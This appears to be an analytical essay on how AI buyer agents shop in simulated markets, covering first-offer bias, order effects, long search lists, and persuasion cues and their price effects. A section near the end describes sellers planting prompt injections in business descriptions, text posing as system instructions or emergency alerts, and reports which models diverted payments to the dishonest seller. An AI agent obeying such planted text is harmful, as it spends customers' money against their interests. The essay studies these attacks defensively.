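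A person telephoning restaurants could reasonably put the cost of each call at 50 cents or more, and would be right to accept the first offer about half the time. For a language model, fetching one more message may cost a cent or two of computing. On that estimate, an agent that pays for the first offer in nine purchases out of ten is stopping far too early, unless it knows that the offers are the same. The buyer agents in Magentic Marketplace had enough information to set a rough standard for offers, because the software gave them the average total price of the customer's items.

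Buyers can save more by comparing offers on a larger purchase, while the cost of looking hardly changes. If quotes for a kitchen are spread evenly between $8,000 and $12,000 and each further quote costs $5 in time, a buyer should accept nothing above $8,200 (the reservation price), which means turning down 95% of quotes. Accepting the first offer is therefore much harder to justify when hiring a contractor than when ordering a plate of flautas.

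### What the first offer costs a customer

In an invented example, a customer values a correct dinner at $20, and three restaurants each offer it at a price between $8 and $12, as above. On average, the first offer to arrive costs $10, the cheaper of two offers costs $9.33, and the cheapest of three costs $9. A buyer agent that always takes the first offer therefore loses its customer an average of $1, or about nine per cent of the $11 gain from the cheapest offer. Waiting for a second offer and taking the cheaper one would avoid two thirds of that loss.

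This assumes that all three offers meet the customer's requirements. We could instead assume that each offer has only a 50% chance of meeting them, regardless of its price.

| What the buyer agent does | Average gain if every offer fits | Average gain if half of offers fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for the first offer without checking it | $10.00 | $0.00 |
| Pays for the cheapest offer without checking it | $11.00 | $1.00 |
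| Checks each offer and pays for the first that fits | $10.00 | $8.75 |
| Checks every offer and pays for the cheapest that fits | $11.00 | $9.13 |

When half of the offers fit, an agent that pays for the first one without checking it breaks even. Waiting for all three offers and taking the cheapest, still without checking, adds $1. Checking offers against the requirements and taking the first suitable one adds $8.75, only 38 cents less than taking the cheapest suitable one. First-proposal bias can therefore do much more harm by leading an agent to accept an unsuitable offer than by leading it to overpay.

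The other experiments also suggest that how often an agent takes the first proposal is, on its own, a poor measure of how well it buys. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal in at least 93 per cent of its purchases, yet it came near the best possible welfare with perfect search. It could do both because an agent can ask questions in text messages before any proposal arrives. If it asks about the patio first and invites a proposal only from a restaurant that has one, the first proposal is already a sound one. It can also ask three restaurants for their prices and request a proposal only from the cheapest, and the statistics would count that careful comparison as first-proposal bias. GPT-4o took the first proposal just as often but achieved noticeably less for its customers.

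The habit should cost more in long lists of search results, where the earliest proposal is more likely to be a bad one.

### The warning of a race for speed

Bansal and colleagues worry more about how this bias will change sellers' behavior than about its effect on any single purchase. They argue that if buyer agents take the first offer they receive, a business gains more from answering faster than from improving its food or cutting its prices, so sellers will compete on response time and neglect everything else.

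Sellers can compete on reply speed only if buyer agents write to several of them at about the same time. An agent that contacts one business and waits for the answer before deciding will get its first proposal from whichever business it approached first. Faster replies would not help the other sellers, who would compete for a good place in the search results instead. Bansal and colleagues write that search order becomes critical once agents have a first-proposal bias. In their position test, however, the proprietary models chose almost evenly across the list, which suggests that these models did not simply contact the first business listed and stop there.

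If agents do write to several sellers at once, speed would matter, and some of the effects would be harmless or even useful. Customers like quick answers, so a reply in two seconds is better than one in two minutes. But paying for faster hardware to save a tenth of a second that no customer would notice is a waste. Worse, sellers might save time by being careless. A seller agent that sends a proposal without checking whether the restaurant has the patio the customer asked about will beat an honest rival that looks it up. If buyers don't check either, the customer can end up with the zero in the table above.

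The effect on prices could be larger than the effect on speed. A seller that knows buyers will not compare offers has no reason to charge $9 instead of $12, and perhaps no reason to charge less than $20 if a correct dinner is worth that much to the customer. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that when checking each additional seller takes buyers even a little time or money, competing sellers can all end up charging the monopoly price. In the example, the first offer costs the customer $1 more than the cheapest while prices stay between $8 and $12. If every seller raised its price to $20, the customer would gain nothing from the purchase.

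Magentic Marketplace could not show either development because its prices were fixed and its sellers did not learn. It is also unclear how high a first offer the agents would have accepted, since they knew the average price and may have refused anything far above it. Researchers could find out by raising the price of the first proposal in small steps, with cheaper proposals to follow, until the agent waits. This would measure the agent's reservation price directly and show whether sellers can ignore price competition. Without that test, the speed race is a reasonable prediction from a small experiment on the order of proposals, and the talk's statement that "speed beats quality" goes beyond the evidence.

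### Order effects in PriceBench

*PriceBench*, by Pavel Kireyev of the London School of Economics, tests what a model chooses when it sees all the options at once. It asked 28 language models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, to book a room in New York. Each of its 3,600 tasks described two or three real hotels with their price, stars, review score and other details, and the model replied with the letter of the hotel it chose. Every model did each task twice, with the order of the hotels swapped the second time.

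For the pairs, Kireyev fitted a formula to each model's bookings:

Pr(A) = σ(c + f(p_A) − f(p_B) + (x_A − x_B)·γ)

Here Pr(A) is the probability that the model books the hotel in the first slot, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The terms with *f* compare the two prices, and *x* stands for the other details, each with a weight in γ. The constant *c* measures how much the model favors the first slot, whichever hotel is in it. Swapping the order of the hotels separates this bias from the model's preferences between hotels.

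Five of the 28 models, all small and open, booked the earlier-listed hotel almost regardless of what it was: Llama 3.2 1B every time, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 0.6B about 99 per cent of the time, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B 88 per cent of the time. *PriceBench* calls these models position-locked and notes that whoever controls the order of the listings controls their bookings. None of the proprietary models was locked. Several other models favoured one position but still took the hotels themselves into account. Google's larger Gemma 3 models chose the earlier hotel up to 66 per cent of the time and Mistral-Nemo 12B 81 per cent, while the Qwen3 models other than the smallest chose it only about 20 per cent of the time.

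The Qwen3 results in *PriceBench* agree well with Magentic Marketplace. Qwen3 4B chose the earlier of two hotels in 22.7 per cent of cases, and the first of five in under two per cent. Bansal and colleagues had found a closely related model choosing the last of three businesses in more than half of about 15 purchases. Because the far larger *PriceBench* experiment found the same bias towards the end of a list, that earlier result is much less likely to be a fluke.

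The check for position in *PriceBench* is closer to the position test than to a test of Magentic Marketplace's first-proposal effect, though the paper presents it as the latter. Its models saw all the hotels together and answered once. None had to decide whether to pay now or wait for another offer, and *PriceBench* says it did not test agents that work over many turns, so it cannot show whether models released in 2026 still pay for the first proposal. It does show that the more capable ones can compare two or three options when given them.

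Buyer agents also differ in how they weigh price against quality. On tasks with two hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini, which gave more weight to reviews and less to price, averaged $393. Kireyev also estimated how much more each model would pay for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, for a room at $250. The estimates ranged from $68 to $1,071. Stronger models chose more consistently, but they did not reliably lean towards either price or quality. In a real market, where suitable orders differ in quality, making an agent wait for several offers would not guarantee that it picks the one its customer would have picked.

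### Collecting offers and shuffling them

The most direct remedy is for the server to hold proposals until every business the agent contacted has answered or a deadline has passed, and then deliver them together. Sellers would then gain nothing by answering before the others. In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a similar change for stock exchanges, where trading firms spend heavily to be a fraction of a second faster than each other. Exchanges would collect orders over short intervals and process each batch together. A delay of a few seconds would hardly bother anyone ordering dinner, but contractors who need a person to approve a quote would need a deadline of hours or days.

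Once the server holds several proposals, it can also shuffle them. Shuffling helps sellers more than customers. A position-locked model that receives offers in random order picks sellers at random, so it treats them equally over time, but its customer pays $10 on average instead of $9. As a stricter check, the buyer agent's own software could present the offers twice, in opposite orders, and pay only if the model picks the same one both times. A position-locked model would fail this check on the first try because it would pick a different offer each time.

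Bansal and colleagues tested none of these remedies, although they call for such experiments. *PriceBench* comes closest, since it swapped the order of options in every task, but it did this to measure the bias and not to protect a buyer. It also tested whether the five locked models would still choose the first option if they answered with some randomness instead of always giving their most likely reply. Four of them still chose it at least 89 per cent of the time. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, dropped to 52 per cent, but price and quality then had almost no effect on its choices. Kireyev also let five other models reason in writing before they answered. All five then gave less weight to review scores relative to price, but none of them had been locked to begin with.

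Collecting proposals would probably work for models that can already compare options, and in the example above it would be worth up to $1 on a $10 dinner. It would do little to prevent unsuitable purchases, because proposals in Magentic Marketplace do not list amenities. An agent with three proposals would still have to ask each restaurant about the patio. If sellers had to state their amenities in the proposal, ordinary software could discard the unsuitable ones before they reached the language model.

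## More search results and worse purchases

In the restaurant market, Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results that lexical search returned from three to 100, and consumer welfare fell for all five models they tested. A buyer agent can easily write to a hundred restaurants, while a person may look at ten names and telephone two, so the agent should be able to make better use of a long list of results.

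### From three results to a hundred

The table shows approximate totals for 100 customers. The best possible total was about $2,200.

| Model | 3 results | 100 results | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | $2,000 | $1,100 | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | 6% |

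These totals come from the Microsoft blog post by Bansal and colleagues, who give GPT-5's final total as $1,400 in the text but about $1,100 in their description of the chart. The lower figure is probably right, because the paper reports a 44 per cent fall, which would leave about $1,120. The paper also reports falls of 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, close to what the rounded totals imply.

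The longer list also changed how the five models ranked. GPT-5 fell from first with three results to fourth with 100, while GPT-4o rose from last to second.

Customers had at least as much choice with the longer list. If the agent sends the same query, a list of 100 results should include the three it would have received before, so an agent that ignored the other 97 would do just as well as with the short list. But the longer list added very little real choice, because so few restaurants carry a customer's full order that nearly all the additional results are unsuitable. GPT-5 came close to the optimum with three results, so the search must usually have put a suitable restaurant near the top, unless the agent made several searches.

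### How many businesses the agents contacted

Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o sent between five and ten messages per customer at every list length, and Claude Sonnet 4 sent 10 to 15. GPT-5 sent more messages as the list grew, but levelled off at about 40. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash kept sending more as the list grew, going from about five messages to more than 110.

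In the blog post, Bansal and colleagues say that Gemini contacted over 100 businesses. But the chart counts messages, and some were probably second messages to the same business. According to the paper, Gemini wrote to every business it was shown, which would be about 100.

Gemini's result rules out the explanation that agents did worse because they contacted too few businesses. Gemini contacted all of them and still lost about a fifth of its welfare, while GPT-4.1 contacted a handful and lost eight per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 sent about as many messages with 100 results as with three, yet its welfare fell by two thirds, so it was either writing to the wrong businesses or handling their answers worse.

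### Overpaying, unsuitable orders and missing orders

By a rough estimate from the scoring rule, overpaying could account for at most about $400 of each of these losses. Suppose, as before, that an average order costs $20 and a correct one is worth $40 to the customer. An optimum of $22 per customer then means that the cheapest suitable restaurant charges about $18, $2 below average. If prices spread about as far above the average as below it, the most expensive suitable one charges about $22. A buyer agent that always chose it would score about $1,800 for 100 customers, compared with the optimum of $2,200.

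Claude Sonnet 4's total fell by $1,200. If all its customers had still received correct orders, they must have paid an average of $34 each, far more than these restaurants are likely to have charged. At least $800 of the fall must therefore have come from orders that failed a requirement or were never placed. A customer with an unsuitable order loses the full $40 of value, and a customer with no order loses the $22 that the best purchase would have brought. The table shows how many more cases of either kind, per 100 customers, would explain each model's whole fall.

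| Model | Messages per customer, 100 results | Extra unsuitable orders | Or extra missing orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10–15 | 30 | 55 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | About 40 | 23 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Over 110 | 9 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–10 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 5–10 | 3 | 5 |

The true figures are probably a mixture of the two, and the design of the market suggests that missing orders played a large part. Almost every restaurant that a longer list adds lacks at least one of the customer's dishes. A proposal lists the dishes it covers, so a buyer agent can see that the flautas are missing, although it cannot see that the patio is. To buy from one of these restaurants, the agent would have to ignore the missing dish. Claude Sonnet 4 may sometimes have bought anyway, but it may more often have written to ten restaurants without flautas and then given up without ordering.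 Bansal and colleagues say that it frequently contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted and stopped searching too early.

Some agents may also have run out of steps before they paid. An agent that writes to 100 restaurants and then reads their answers could reach the default limit of 100 steps. Bansal and colleagues do not report whether they raised the limit or how often agents reached it.

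### How a longer list could lead to a worse purchase

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the damage builds up in stages. A longer list contains more unsuitable businesses, and the buyer agent starts conversations with some of them. Their answers fill the agent's context window, the text it can consider when deciding what to do next. Some of these businesses also make proposals, so the first proposal to arrive is more likely to be poor. Since buyer agents usually accept the first proposal, the agent may pay for it before a better one arrives.

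The researchers also hypothesize that some models, such as GPT-4.1, are better at guessing which businesses to contact, while the extra results confuse GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which then contact fewer of the best ones. They think the effect may come from the limits of these agents and the design of this market, not from agent markets in general.

Gemini cannot simply have accepted the first proposal it received. If it had written to 100 restaurants, two of which suited the customer, and paid whichever answered first, only two orders in a hundred would have been correct, and the customers would have lost about $19 each, or $1,900 in total. Gemini actually gained them $1,350, so most unsuitable restaurants must have made no proposal, or Gemini must have turned their proposals down. Poor offers arriving early could still account for the nine or so extra unsuitable orders that would explain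 Gemini's fall.

For Claude Sonnet 4, a poor choice of contacts is the more likely cause, because the number of messages it sent hardly changed. The agent had little to base that choice on except the businesses' own advertising. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of how sellers' wording influences AI shoppers, reports that agents default to the first option when the content gives them little basis for choosing. That habit would help the customer if the best matches were at the top of the list. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o may have lost so little because they wrote to the first few restaurants and ignored the rest, which would take less judgment than an educated guess.

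The position of listings in a long list can also cause trouble. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five language models with human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The models inspected more listings than people did, but they were least likely to inspect those in the middle of the list. Language models have a known weakness for information in the middle of a long text, and a list of 100 has many more listings in the middle than a list of three. The models neglected the middle less when they spent more effort on reasoning. GPT-5's 44 per cent fall was measured with minimal reasoning, so it may overstate what the model would lose at a higher setting.

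Some evidence also counts against blaming a crowded context. *Looking Is Not Picking* examines cases in which a model called the wrong software tool from a long menu. In 80 per cent of these failures, the model's attention (a measure of how strongly it draws on each part of the text) was highest on the correct tool, compared with 21 per cent expected by chance. The models seem to have identified the right tool but called another. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses, and choosing a tool differs from shopping, but the result is a reason to test the crowding explanation before accepting it.

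### Experiments that would separate the causes

The easiest test would use the stored messages and need no new runs. The researchers could sort the customers who did badly into three groups: those whose agent never contacted a suitable restaurant, those whose agent contacted one but paid another, and those whose agent received a suitable proposal and paid nobody. If the main problem was the agents' choice of which restaurants to contact, rather than what happened afterward, the first group would be large.

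New experiments could then change one stage at a time.

| Change | What a recovery in welfare would show |
|---|---|
| The agent sees 100 results, but the software contacts the three best matches for it | Agents were choosing the wrong businesses to contact |
| The agent contacts all 100, but the software removes conversations with businesses that lack a dish before the agent decides | The extra text was confusing the agent |
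| The server holds all proposals until every business has answered | Poor offers were winning by arriving early |
| GPT-5 repeats the experiment with more reasoning | The model had the ability but was not using it |

In the existing data, the share of unsuitable restaurants rises with the number of options, so it is unclear which of the two makes agents buy badly. A further experiment could separate them by having the search return 100 restaurants that all meet the customer's requirements but charge different prices. If agents then bought well, the unsuitable options would be the problem, but if they still bought badly, they would have trouble with the number of options itself, which psychologists call choice overload.

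### Choice overload in people

The psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known study of choice overload in 2000. They set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop with either 24 jams or six. Sixty per cent of passing shoppers stopped at the larger display, compared with 40 per cent at the smaller one. But only three per cent of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one. In another of their experiments, people who chose a chocolate from 30 kinds were less satisfied with it than people who chose from six.

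Later researchers found that the effect was unreliable. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, although individual results varied widely in both directions. In 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman looked for what explained the variation and found that having more options was more likely to cause trouble when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, people did not know what they wanted, or they meant to choose and not just browse.

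Each buyer agent had a written list of the dishes and amenities it needed. According to Chernev and his colleagues, knowing exactly what they want should protect people from choice overload. Somebody might also reasonably buy any of the 24 jams, whereas nearly all of the 100 restaurants were wrong for the customer. An agent that gave up without buying may therefore not have found an acceptable restaurant, while a shopper who walked away from the jam had plenty of acceptable choices. The human studies mostly measured whether people bought anything and how they felt afterwards, but Microsoft's researchers measured how close each purchase came to a known best answer.

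So the shared name is weak evidence of a shared cause. A closer human parallel is a 2005 finding by the marketing researcher Kristin Diehl that people who searched further through a list sorted from best to worst could end up with worse choices. The options further down were poorer, and looking at them made people less selective. Microsoft's researchers propose a similar explanation for their agents, and they also studied lists with the best options first.

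A bias that people and language models share may differ in strength between them. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that language models respond far more strongly than people to nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. A weak cue that barely affected people had larger effects on the models, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Estimates of choice overload in people are therefore a poor guide to how much a buyer agent will lose from seeing more search results.

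### Stopping on the first page

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in much larger catalogues. Two of the four researchers, Will Epperson and Zezhou Huang, had also worked on Magentic Marketplace. The agents shopped on nine imitation sites, clicking through ordinary web pages rather than talking to seller agents. In each task, exactly one product met all the requirements and was best on every preference, such as the lowest price. Each task had two versions with identical products and prices. The site was neutral in one version. In the other, it steered shoppers in eight common ways, including sponsored listings, biased rankings and fees that appear late, but made no false statements about products.

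The hardest tasks had 2,112 products spread over 88 pages. On the neutral site, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in 2026, bought the best product in 90 per cent of runs when set to high reasoning effort. A long catalogue therefore doesn't by itself prevent a recent agent from choosing well. The experiment is only loosely comparable to Magentic Marketplace, because these agents could filter and sort products and read their details on a page, while Microsoft's had to ask each restaurant for details such as whether it had a patio. Still, the result supports the suggestion by Bansal and colleagues that the decline they saw is not inherent to agents.

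On the steering site, the same model never bought the best product in 50 runs. In each run it stopped on the first of the 88 pages and bought something that met the basic requirements, which Li and colleagues call premature search closure. The failure seems to come from length and steering together, since the same model found the best product in 90 per cent of runs on a steering site with roughly 70 products per task. Stopping early can lead to a much worse purchase if the site's owner decides what goes on the first page, but it makes little difference if that page is a fair sample of the catalogue.

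These losses would look smaller under Microsoft's scoring. In the large catalogue, the agents bought products that met the requirements but were not the best, and in Magentic Marketplace that mistake would cost a customer only the difference in price. Stopping early can explain a fall as large as Claude Sonnet 4's only if the agent stops before finding anything suitable or pays for something unsuitable.

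Seeing more of the options did not always help either. Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top of the results and changed nothing else. Before the move, the agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. The move changed how they judged the product as well as how often they looked at it.

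Older models did much worse on the steering sites. At low reasoning effort, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored at or near zero in the general shop, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 51.7 per cent. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had coped best with Microsoft's long lists. If they did so by keeping to the top results, as suggested above, that habit would have hurt their customers here, because the steering site put the wrong products at the top. Some recent models also stop early without any steering. *MemoryArena* (2026), a test of agents' memory, includes an example in which GPT-5-mini bought the first plausible moisturiser for $19.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept looking and found a better match for $13.45. This single example doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

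Li and colleagues then tried to make agents search for longer. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol a tool that it could call before paying. The tool prompted it to justify, using what it had seen on the site, that its search was complete and that no missing fact could change the decision. They also had it write down the customer's requirements at the start and keep to them. With both changes, it bought the best product in 80 per cent of runs in the large catalogue, up from zero. It did so in 67 per cent of runs with the tool alone and 7 per cent with the written requirements alone. With written advice to search widely and check before buying, but without the tool, it did so in 13 per cent.

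Each of these percentages comes from 15 runs, so 80 per cent means 12 successes. The researchers also designed the tool to address the same failures they then tested it on. It more than doubled the running time and hardly helped Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, which reached 4.2 per cent in the general shop. Still, the gap between 12 successes and two is large and suggests that agents need a firm check on when they may stop more than they need advice.

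### When each look costs money

Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested a more ordinary reason to stop searching early, the cost of looking. Their software, Tool-Lab, hides each detail of a product until the agent asks for it, so the researchers can see which details it looked up. In their working paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, eight language models chose between packets of coffee, according to Market Business News. The best choice was the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight. The researchers gave some agents this goal explicitly and gave others a vaguer one. Each detail was either free or cost a simulated $10.

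| Goal | Looking is free | Each look costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 94% | 83% |
| Vague | 89% | 29% |

The figures are the average share of sessions in which the model chose the coffee with the lowest unit price. The vague goal alone lowered the share by five percentage points and the cost alone by 11, but together they lowered it by 65. Agents with a vague goal and a cost often failed to ask for the weight of the packet, which is needed to work out a unit price. They also often failed to ask for the cents, which Tool-Lab stored separately from the dollars. Real shops do not split prices this way, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field and found that the models could still leave out the weight.

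The fall to 29 per cent may not be a mistake. Under the reservation-price rule, a shopper who could save only a dollar or two on coffee should take the first acceptable packet rather than pay $10 to look for a better price. If the $10 is a real cost to the customer, the agents with the specific goal arguably did worse, because they spent more on searching than they could save on the coffee. But they did follow their instructions, which didn't include a way to weigh the cost of searching against a better price.

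Microsoft's buyer agents, by contrast, had a specific goal, and their messages cost the customer nothing. Tool-Lab's agents did best under those conditions, so a vague request does not explain why Microsoft's agents bought badly from long lists. They may have acted as though looking cost money, perhaps because developers train models to finish tasks in few steps, but nobody has tested that in this market. Language models also do not seem to follow one consistent rule about the cost of looking. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that they sometimes paid too much for information and sometimes ignored information they already had.

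## Sellers who used false claims and hidden instructions

In the earlier experiments, the businesses advertised themselves but were not told to lie. Bansal and colleagues also ran markets in which one business filled its description with false claims, or with text meant to take control of the buyer agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to these tactics. Three other models sent all or most of their payments to the dishonest business when it tried to take control of them.

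### Six versions of a business description

Nobody in Magentic Marketplace checks the descriptions that businesses write, so every buyer agent whose search finds a business sees any lies in its description before asking anyone a question. The researchers compared an honest description with five dishonest ones.

| Condition | What the description contained |
|---|---|
| Control | An ordinary advertisement |
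| Authority | Invented restaurant awards, an organic certificate and a top hygiene rating |
| Social proof | An invented number of satisfied customers, a claim to be the best-rated in the city, and a made-up review |
| Loss aversion | Warnings that nearby restaurants might cause food poisoning |
| Weaker prompt injection | Text posing as a system instruction to choose this business |
| Stronger prompt injection | Text posing as an emergency alert, which accused competitors of serious offences and told agents to avoid them |

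Appeals to authority, social proof and loss aversion are old sales techniques that also work on people. Prompt injection is text planted by a third party that an agent may mistake for instructions. It can work because a language model receives the customer's request, the search results and the sellers' messages as one long text. Developers train models to follow the customer and treat the rest as information, but a seller can still make a message look like an official instruction, and the model has to recognize that it isn't one.

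The researchers counted how many of a possible three payments went to the dishonest business and how many went to the others, then averaged the counts over their runs. If they did their usual five runs, each average covers 15 purchases, as the first-proposal rates also suggest. One purchase then changes the average by 0.2.

The effect of a lie is the change from the control. Bansal and colleagues show this change in a chart but do not state it in numbers. An average of 1.0 for the dishonest business is not necessarily a sign of manipulation, because with two equally good competitors it would get about one payment in three with an honest description.

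### Which agents paid the dishonest business

| Model | Invented credentials or popularity | Weaker injection | Stronger injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Little effect | About half of payments diverted (restaurants) |
| GPT-4o | Accounts differ | All or most payments diverted | All or most payments diverted |
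| GPT-OSS-20b | More payments to the dishonest business | All or most payments diverted | All or most payments diverted |
| Qwen3-4B | More payments to the dishonest business | All or most payments diverted | All or most payments diverted |
| Qwen3-14b | Too few purchases to tell | Too few purchases to tell | Too few purchases to tell |

The experiment covered both restaurants and contractors, but the researchers describe only one difference between the two markets in words. They write that Gemini's mean payment dropped to 1.6 in the restaurant market under the stronger injection. A drop makes sense only if the figure counts payments to the honest businesses, which is how Bansal and colleagues describe the effect in their blog post. If every customer still bought something, the dishonest restaurant received the other 1.4, or nearly half of the payments.

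Gemini resisted the plain warnings about food poisoning but not the stronger injection, which made a similar accusation. The injection may have worked because it presented the accusation as an official alert. But it also accused a competitor by name and told agents whom not to contact, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered.

The paper and the blog post differ on three models. According to the blog post's text, Sonnet 4 resisted every attack, but the chart beside it and the paper both name Sonnet 4.5. The text is probably a slip, in which case there is no result for Sonnet 4. The chart's caption describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini, but GPT-4.1 isn't among the chart's six models, and the paper lists it as resistant. The caption probably means GPT-4o, which is in the chart and did badly. The paper also includes GPT-4o among the models that paid more under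 ordinary persuasion, while the blog post limits that weakness to GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B.

Each condition had 15 purchases, so a business that won all of them could have a true success rate as low as 80 per cent, and one that won none could have a rate as high as 20 per cent. Even at 80 per cent, the injections clearly worked on the weaker models. Sonnet 4.5 resisted five kinds of manipulation in two lines of business, so a success rate as high as 20 per cent against it is unlikely.

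A model that resists these five texts may still give in to others. In a later experiment, researchers at Microsoft had agents haggle over coffee beans in a simplified version of the marketplace. The agents withstood obvious pressure but gave in to whimsical tactics, such as a buyer's claim that it had to stick to a price set by a random number generator. The researchers' examples are of buyers persuading sellers, so they don't show how buyer agents would respond. But a business could search for an unusual sales pitch in the same way.

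### Diverted payments and lost welfare

A count of payments shows who received the money, but not whether the customer got a bad deal. The scoring rule from the other experiments can measure that. The usual order costs $20 on average and is worth $40 to the customer if it meets every requirement. Suppose the agent would otherwise have bought a suitable order from an honest restaurant for $18, leaving the customer $22 better off.

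| What the dishonest restaurant sells | Customer's gain | Loss caused by the lie |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable order at $18 | $22 | $0 |
| A suitable order at $22 | $18 | $4 |
| An order at $18 without the required patio | −$18 | $40 |

In all three cases the restaurant diverts the same payment, but the customer's loss ranges from nothing to $40. More generally, if a share *q* of the diverted orders fails a requirement, the average loss is:

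loss = $40 × q + (dishonest price − honest price)

If one diverted order in ten fails a requirement, the customer loses as much on average as from a $4 overcharge.

Bansal and colleagues report the diverted payments but not the lost welfare, and they don't state whether the dishonest business met the customers' requirements or how its prices compared with the others'. If it matched its competitors except in its description, as the three businesses in the position test did, customers lost nothing under the scoring rule and the honest businesses bore the whole loss. If it was an ordinary business in the 300-business market, nearly every diverted order would have failed a requirement, because so few businesses suit a given customer. The researchers could calculate the lost welfare by scoring the purchases they already have.

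*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) uses a market in which a buyer who pays the high-quality price for a low-quality product ends up $4 worse off than if it had bought nothing. This loss was set in advance, so every successful deception hurts a customer.

The scoring rule also misses some of the harm because it gives no value to the quality of the food. A customer who goes to a restaurant for its awards and finds that it has none has lost something the rule doesn't count. None of the five descriptions lied about anything the rule does count, such as a patio. Such a lie would do more damage, since it could cost the customer the full $40, and a buyer agent that asked about the patio would still be fooled if the seller agent repeated the lie.

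As with first-proposal bias, a business that is sure of winning could also raise its price, which the fixed prices ruled out.

### The price of a sales claim

Using a test shop called ABxLab, researchers at the MIT Media Lab had already found that changes in prices, ratings and persuasive wording substantially shift agents' choices. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), Felix Buecheler, Gerardo Berbeglia and Mingyu Guo measured how much more a seller could charge because of a single sentence, which they call a cue.

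They showed a model two products, such as two pairs of headphones, with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. One description ended with an extra sentence, for example a claim to be the best-selling model. The model had to recommend one of the two. The researchers then raised the price of the product with the extra sentence in steps, up to 26 per cent above the other, and looked for the point at which the model chose it only half the time. The premium at that point is the cue's price-equivalent:

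PE = the smallest premium *g* for which S(g) ≤ ½

Here S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the cue when it costs *g* per cent more. For example, GPT-4o recommended headphones advertised as having 10,000 customers until they cost 12.9 per cent more than the others. The claim would let the seller charge about $17 more for a $130 pair.

Each cue was tested in 1,152 trials, with 24 repetitions for each combination of six product pairs and eight prices. Each product carried the cue in half of the trials, and the cue appeared equally often on the first and the second product. The main experiment had 113,472 trials on seven models, with headphones and coffee machines as the products. GPT-4o was tested on the full set of cues.

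| Sentence added to the description | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by experts in the product | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (the other product: one in ten returns it) | 22.3% | Over 26% |
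| Has a printed serial number | 2.0% | 1.5% |

Counting choices doesn't measure how strongly a buyer prefers a product. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with a printed serial number in 99 per cent of trials, almost as often as it chose the best-seller with 10,000 customers (100 per cent). But the serial number only broke a tie, and a price difference of two per cent cancelled its effect. Microsoft's count of payments has the same limitation. A restaurant that wins all three payments may have only a slight advantage, which a cheaper competitor could overcome, or it may be able to charge far more and still win.

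A sentence saying that audio experts recommended a coffee machine was worth only 1.9 per cent with GPT-4o. Dishonest sellers would have to invent credentials that suit the product, which would not be difficult.

The models differed widely in how they responded to the same sentences about headphones.

| Model | 10,000 customers | 100,000 customers | Experts | Nine in ten keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
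| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | Over 110% | Over 110% | 1.9% | Over 110% |

In a simple model of these choices, a cue's price-equivalent is the size of the cue's effect divided by the buyer's sensitivity to price, so a very high figure can come from a strong cue or from low sensitivity to price. Amazon's small Nova Micro kept choosing the best-seller even at more than double the price, but it also barely responded to prices. Given two identical products, one of them ten per cent more expensive, it chose the more expensive one 44 per cent of the time. The low figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 similarly reflect its high sensitivity to price. At equal prices it still preferred the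 product that experts recommended in 75 per cent of trials, but a small price difference was enough to change its choice.

The result for GPT-4o supports the paper's account of the Microsoft experiment over the blog post's, since ordinary claims of authority and popularity can strongly affect that model. Sonnet did comparatively well in both experiments, although they tested different versions of it.

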